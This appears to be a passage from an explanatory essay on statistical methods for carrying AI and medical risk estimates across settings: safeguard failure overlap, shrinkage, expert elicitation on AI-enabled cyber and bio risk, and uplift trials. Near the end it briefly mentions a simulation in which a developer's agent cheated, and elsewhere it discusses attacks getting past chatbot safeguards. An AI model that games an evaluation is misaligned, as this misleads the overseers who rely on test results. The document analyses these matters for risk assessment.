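The hospital still has to choose whether to install the tool, and a narrower claim may not be enough for that decision. If someone goes ahead anyway, Palia and colleagues would record that person's name, why the remaining uncertainty is tolerable, and what would trigger a new review.

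### What group totals allow for members

Group totals sometimes rule out some possibilities for the members. In 1953, three years after Robinson's paper, Duncan and Davis showed how to calculate the limits. Let T be a hospital's overall error rate and X the share of its cases handled with an AI tool. The error rate in cases with the tool must then lie between:

Lowest = the larger of 0 and [T − (1 − X)] / X

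Highest = the smaller of 1 and T / X

The value is highest if as many errors as possible occurred in cases with the tool, and lowest if as many as possible occurred in the other cases.

Hospital A in the earlier invented example used the tool in 20% of its cases and had an overall error rate of 11%. Its error rate with the tool could therefore be anything from 0% to 55% (the true figure was 15%). For cases without the tool, the same reasoning gives 0% to about 14%. The bounds are most useful for a group that includes nearly all the cases. If the hospital had used the tool in 95% of cases, the range for cases with the tool would have been only 6.3% to 11.6%.

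Narrower ranges require assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) explains that one older method gives a single estimate by assuming that each group's rate is the same in every area. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) makes a weaker assumption, that a group's rate may rise or fall in a straight line with the group's share of the area. The paper tests this on 459 datasets with known true answers. In the datasets that passed its checks, the ranges were about 45% narrower on average and still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. These figures exclude the datasets that failed the checks, and the narrower range can miss the true value if the assumption is wrong.

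### What the failure rates of parts allow for a whole

Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards, and each fails on 1% of harmful requests. Those rates show only that both fail on between 0% and 1% of those requests. A developer who multiplies the rates and reports 0.01% is assuming that the failures are independent.

If two safeguards each miss 100 out of 10,000 harmful requests, the number that get past both can range from zero, if they miss completely different requests, to 100, if they miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, one request gets past both on average.

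Adding a third or fourth safeguard doesn't lower the upper limit on the combined failure rate unless the new one fails less often than the others. Without evidence about how failures overlap, the developer can claim only that the set fails no more often than its best safeguard. A stronger claim requires measuring the overlap, as with the chatbot and filter discussed earlier.

If one failure is enough to cause harm, two parts that each fail 1% of the time will cause harm between 1% and 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the figure is 1.99%, almost the same as the upper limit.

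The same problem arises when analysts estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five steps, independence gives about a 3% chance of completing all five, but the step rates alone allow anything from 0% to 50%. (Multiplying is correct if each rate already assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps.)

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, in which case 3% would be too low. Checking every pair of inputs for such links quickly becomes impractical, because five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make 45.

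### Mixing group and local data

A hospital that has tested a tool on 50 of its own cases has some local evidence, but not much. Shrinkage combines it with the average for other hospitals:

Estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × group average

Z, which insurers call credibility, is the weight given to the local data. The best weight depends on how wrong each of the two figures is likely to be.

1. The local rate is off because of chance. With n cases, its error has variance s/n, where s is the variance of a single case's result within a site.
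2. The group average is off because sites differ. Its error has variance v, the variance of the true rates across sites.
3. These errors are uncorrelated, so the average squared error of the estimate is Z² × s/n + (1 − Z)² × v.
4. That sum is smallest when Z = v / (v + s/n). Multiplying the top and bottom by n/v gives Z = n / (n + s/v).

Writing k for s/v gives the usual formula:

Z = n / (n + k)

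Suppose the industry's average failure rate is 2%, k is 150, and the hospital had no failures in 50 trials. Then Z = 50/200 = 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 0% + 0.75 × 2% = 1.5%.

We can get the same answer by counting cases. If the true rates across sites follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, then after y failures in n trials the estimate is:

(y + α) / (n + α + β)

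In this beta-binomial form, α = k × the group average, and β = k − α. In the example, α is 3 and β is 147, so the estimate is (0 + 3) / (50 + 150) = 1.5%. The industry's record has the same effect as 150 earlier cases at the hospital with three failures.

| Failures in 50 local trials | Local rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.0% |

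The beta curve also gives a 95% range for the hospital's true rate. Before the local trials, this range was about 0.4% to 4.8%, as in the opening example. After 50 clean trials, it is about 0.3% to 3.6%. With the 50 trials alone, the zero-failure upper bound on the rate would be about 6%.

### Where k comes from

An analyst should calculate k from results at other sites, because it measures how much sites differ. For yes-or-no outcomes:

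k = [average × (1 − average)] / v − 1

Suppose 20 hospitals each test the tool on 400 cases. Their observed failure rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.34 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.70 points. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives 1.34² − 0.70² = 1.31, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.14 points, and k is about 150. An analyst who forgot to subtract the chance variance would get a k of about 109 and give the local data too much weight.

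The estimate depends on this step. If the true rates varied twice as much, k would be about 37, and no failures in 50 trials would give an estimate of 0.8%. If they varied half as much, k would be about 600 and the estimate would be 1.8%. With results from only three or four sites, analysts can't tell these cases apart, so they should report the estimate for several values of k.

Under the formula, the hospital's own data get half the weight at 150 cases and 90% at 1,350. By then the industry average hardly matters, so the hospital can stop mixing it in.

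Shrinking a hospital's estimate towards a group average makes sense only if the hospital could plausibly belong to that group. The estimate for a children's hospital shouldn't shrink towards an average for adult hospitals just because the formula can be applied. As with the reference class problem, someone has to choose the group.

### Measuring locally, and a test on chest X-rays

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much local measurement can matter. The study tested three AI models on X-ray collections from two American sources and a Spanish hospital. The models judged whether each of six findings, such as fluid around the lungs, was present, and the study measured how often these judgments agreed with each collection's own labels.

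In one case, carrying over the agreement rate from the other sites would have given 97.0%, but the local rate was 60.2%. The 97.0% was probably so high because the findings were rare elsewhere. At the Spanish hospital, one model never reported a finding in 21,862 judgments, so it agreed with the labels whenever they marked a finding absent, which was most of the time. The American intensive care collection had far more sick patients, so a model that never reported findings would disagree with the labels much more often there.

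The researchers then gave several estimation methods between 25 and 200 local labels and used the Brier score to measure how well each predicted agreement on the remaining X-rays. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes (shrinkage, with k estimated from the data) | 0.0853 |
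| A model using only local labels | 0.0855 |
| Adaptive selection from seven methods | 0.1083 |
| One overall rate for every judgment | 0.1177 |

The top two methods, shrinkage and local data alone, are effectively tied. Their scores differed by less than the results changed after switching software versions. The tie is unsurprising because agreement varied so much across findings and sites. That variation makes k small, and shrinkage with a small k gives nearly the same answer as local data alone.

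The last method did poorly even with local labels. For one model, 200 labels from the intensive-care collection were pooled with more than 41,000 judgments from the other two sites, so they barely changed the overall rate. Shrinkage avoids this because the weight on the group depends on how much sites differ, so a large amount of data from elsewhere doesn't automatically outweigh the local sample.

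Adaptive selection failed because the unit changed. For each site, it chose the method that had worked best at the other two, but that was often not the best method for the new site.

The ranges were also too narrow. Empirical-Bayes intervals that should have covered 95% of later results covered 87.0%, and only 78.2% at the intensive-care collection, where the estimates mattered most. The beta-binomial range from the previous example, 0.3% to 3.6%, is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, particularly for a hospital that differs a lot from the others.

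The study is strong evidence that a rate from elsewhere can be badly wrong. It is weak evidence about which estimation method is best, because it covers only three sites and most of the advantage over methods that pool sites came from the intensive-care collection. A human reader also agreed only moderately with the labels (kappa of 0.50), so 60.2% is not the share of judgments that were medically correct.

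A pooled check on prediction intervals can also hide differences between hospitals. If intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover 99% at one hospital and 81% at another of the same size, the pooled coverage is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of cancellation in predictions of deaths in intensive care. Its new method brought coverage closer to the target for all three prediction models when patients from many hospitals were pooled. When each hospital was examined separately, coverage improved less for two models and worsened slightly for the third. A buyer should ask for coverage at each site as well as overall.

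### Weighing the bridging assumption by judgment

Sometimes a decision is due before anyone can take local measurements, as when a company has to decide whether to launch a new kind of product. The decision-maker can then only estimate how likely the bridging assumption is to hold.

Suppose a test found a failure rate of 1%. An analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that this rate will carry over to the product and expects a rate of 10% otherwise. The estimate is:

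0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

The result is more than four times the measured rate, and most of it comes from the case where the assumption fails. The table below shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Chance that the 1% carries over | Otherwise 2% | Otherwise 10% | Otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 21.3% |

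Doubling the measured rate from 1% to 2% would raise the 4.6% estimate only to 5.2%. More test data of the same kind would therefore barely change the estimate, and the analyst should instead spend the time finding out what happens if the assumption fails.

An average failure rate of 4.6% is suitable for estimating the expected number of failures. It is misleading for a company that can't tolerate a rate above 5%, because the analyst thinks the rate is either 1% or 10%, with a 40% chance that it is 10%.

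The same method can lower an alarming figure. Suppose an attack on an AI agent works 20% of the time in a laboratory. If there is a 30% chance that this rate carries over to an office product, and the rate would otherwise be 1%, the estimated success rate for the product is 6.7%.

### Are the numbers invented?

The 60% and the 10% are judgments, and writing them down doesn't make them more accurate. But a company that uses the measured 1% is also making a judgment, because it is acting as if the rate were certain to carry over.

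The analyst can often avoid needing an exact number by working backwards from the decision. Suppose the company will launch only if the expected failure rate is below 3%. If the failure rate would be 10% when the 1% doesn't carry over, the chance that it does carry over must be more than (10 − 3) / (10 − 1), or about 78%. The company then only has to decide whether the chance is above 78%, and people who would have said 40% and 60% can agree that it isn't.

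Stating the numbers also shows where people disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for publishing estimates from nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts' estimates of how much AI helps attackers varied more as the AI became more capable. The paper sensibly advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

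Even a little local evidence can replace a lot of judgment. If the company in the example could run 50 realistic trials and saw no failures, that result would be about 117 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%. The chance that the 1% carries over would rise from 60% to over 99%, and the estimate would fall from 4.6% to just over 1%. (This assumes that 1% and 10% are the only possibilities, so the real gain would be smaller.)

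### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, used structured expert judgment to turn scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, into estimates of risk. The experts considered a criminal group trying to create malicious software for an attack on a large company. They knew that the group's estimated chance of success without AI was 25%. For each of five puzzles, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

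The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. But they had worked in two groups that disagreed. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that solving such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real attacks, in which many problems are connected.

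This disagreement is about the bridging assumption, so more puzzle scores wouldn't resolve it. The researchers recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts within each group also discussed their answers, so five or six similar figures are not independent opinions.

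*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of the method. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set of answers without forcing a consensus. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using AI models as the experts, but these can share blind spots with the AI whose risk they are estimating.

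Experts have also linked benchmarks to the risk of biological attacks and accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. An OpenAI model had matched such a team by April 2025, though most participants had expected this to happen after 2030.

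### How expert judgment compared with a trial

Nobody can check the 1.5% directly, but a later trial tested one assumption behind such estimates, that AI help lets beginners do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

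Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. (Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.)

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |

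Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Knowing the subject wasn't enough to judge how test results would carry over to laboratory work. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reviews established methods for collecting expert judgments, which include giving more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. The superforecasters' lead here supports that approach, although the groups were small.

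In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Someone who expected a similar gain in the laboratory trial would have been far off.

The trial doesn't prove that AI gives no help, however. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, which was reasonable for such a small trial.

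### When no discount is needed

Some claims already match their evidence, even though they sound broad.

**Claims that something exists.** If a model writes a working attack in one test, the claim that it can do so needs no discount, however low its success rate. As in the earlier chemical-weapon example, the claim doesn't extend to every product built on the model.

**Totals.** A regulator who needs a national injury count can use it as it stands, as in the earlier example of 100 hospitals.

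A single confirmed case of a bank's assistant revealing one customer's data to another disproves the claim that it never does so. The bank can act on a failure this severe without estimating how often it happens.

### Discounting unwelcome claims only

People can easily find reasons why an unwelcome result doesn't apply. A developer might dismiss a simulation in which its agent cheated as artificial, then cite the same simulation when a later version behaves well. If the simulation is too unlike real use for the first result to count, the second doesn't count either. A critic makes the same mistake by accepting every laboratory attack as evidence but rejecting every test that finds no problem.

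To check for this, a reader can imagine the same study with the opposite result and ask whether they would apply the same discount. Choosing the discount before seeing the result is even better. Parry and colleagues similarly asked forecasters in advance how different trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk.

Evidence for and against a risk isn't always equally strong. One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but it can't be ruled out just because one attempt failed. It can also be right to act more cautiously when a mistake could kill people. That caution belongs in the decision, for example in a rule to delay launch if there is even a 10% chance of a severe failure. If the analyst also raises the estimated chance to be on the safe side, they count the same caution twice, and nobody else can tell how large they thought the risk was.
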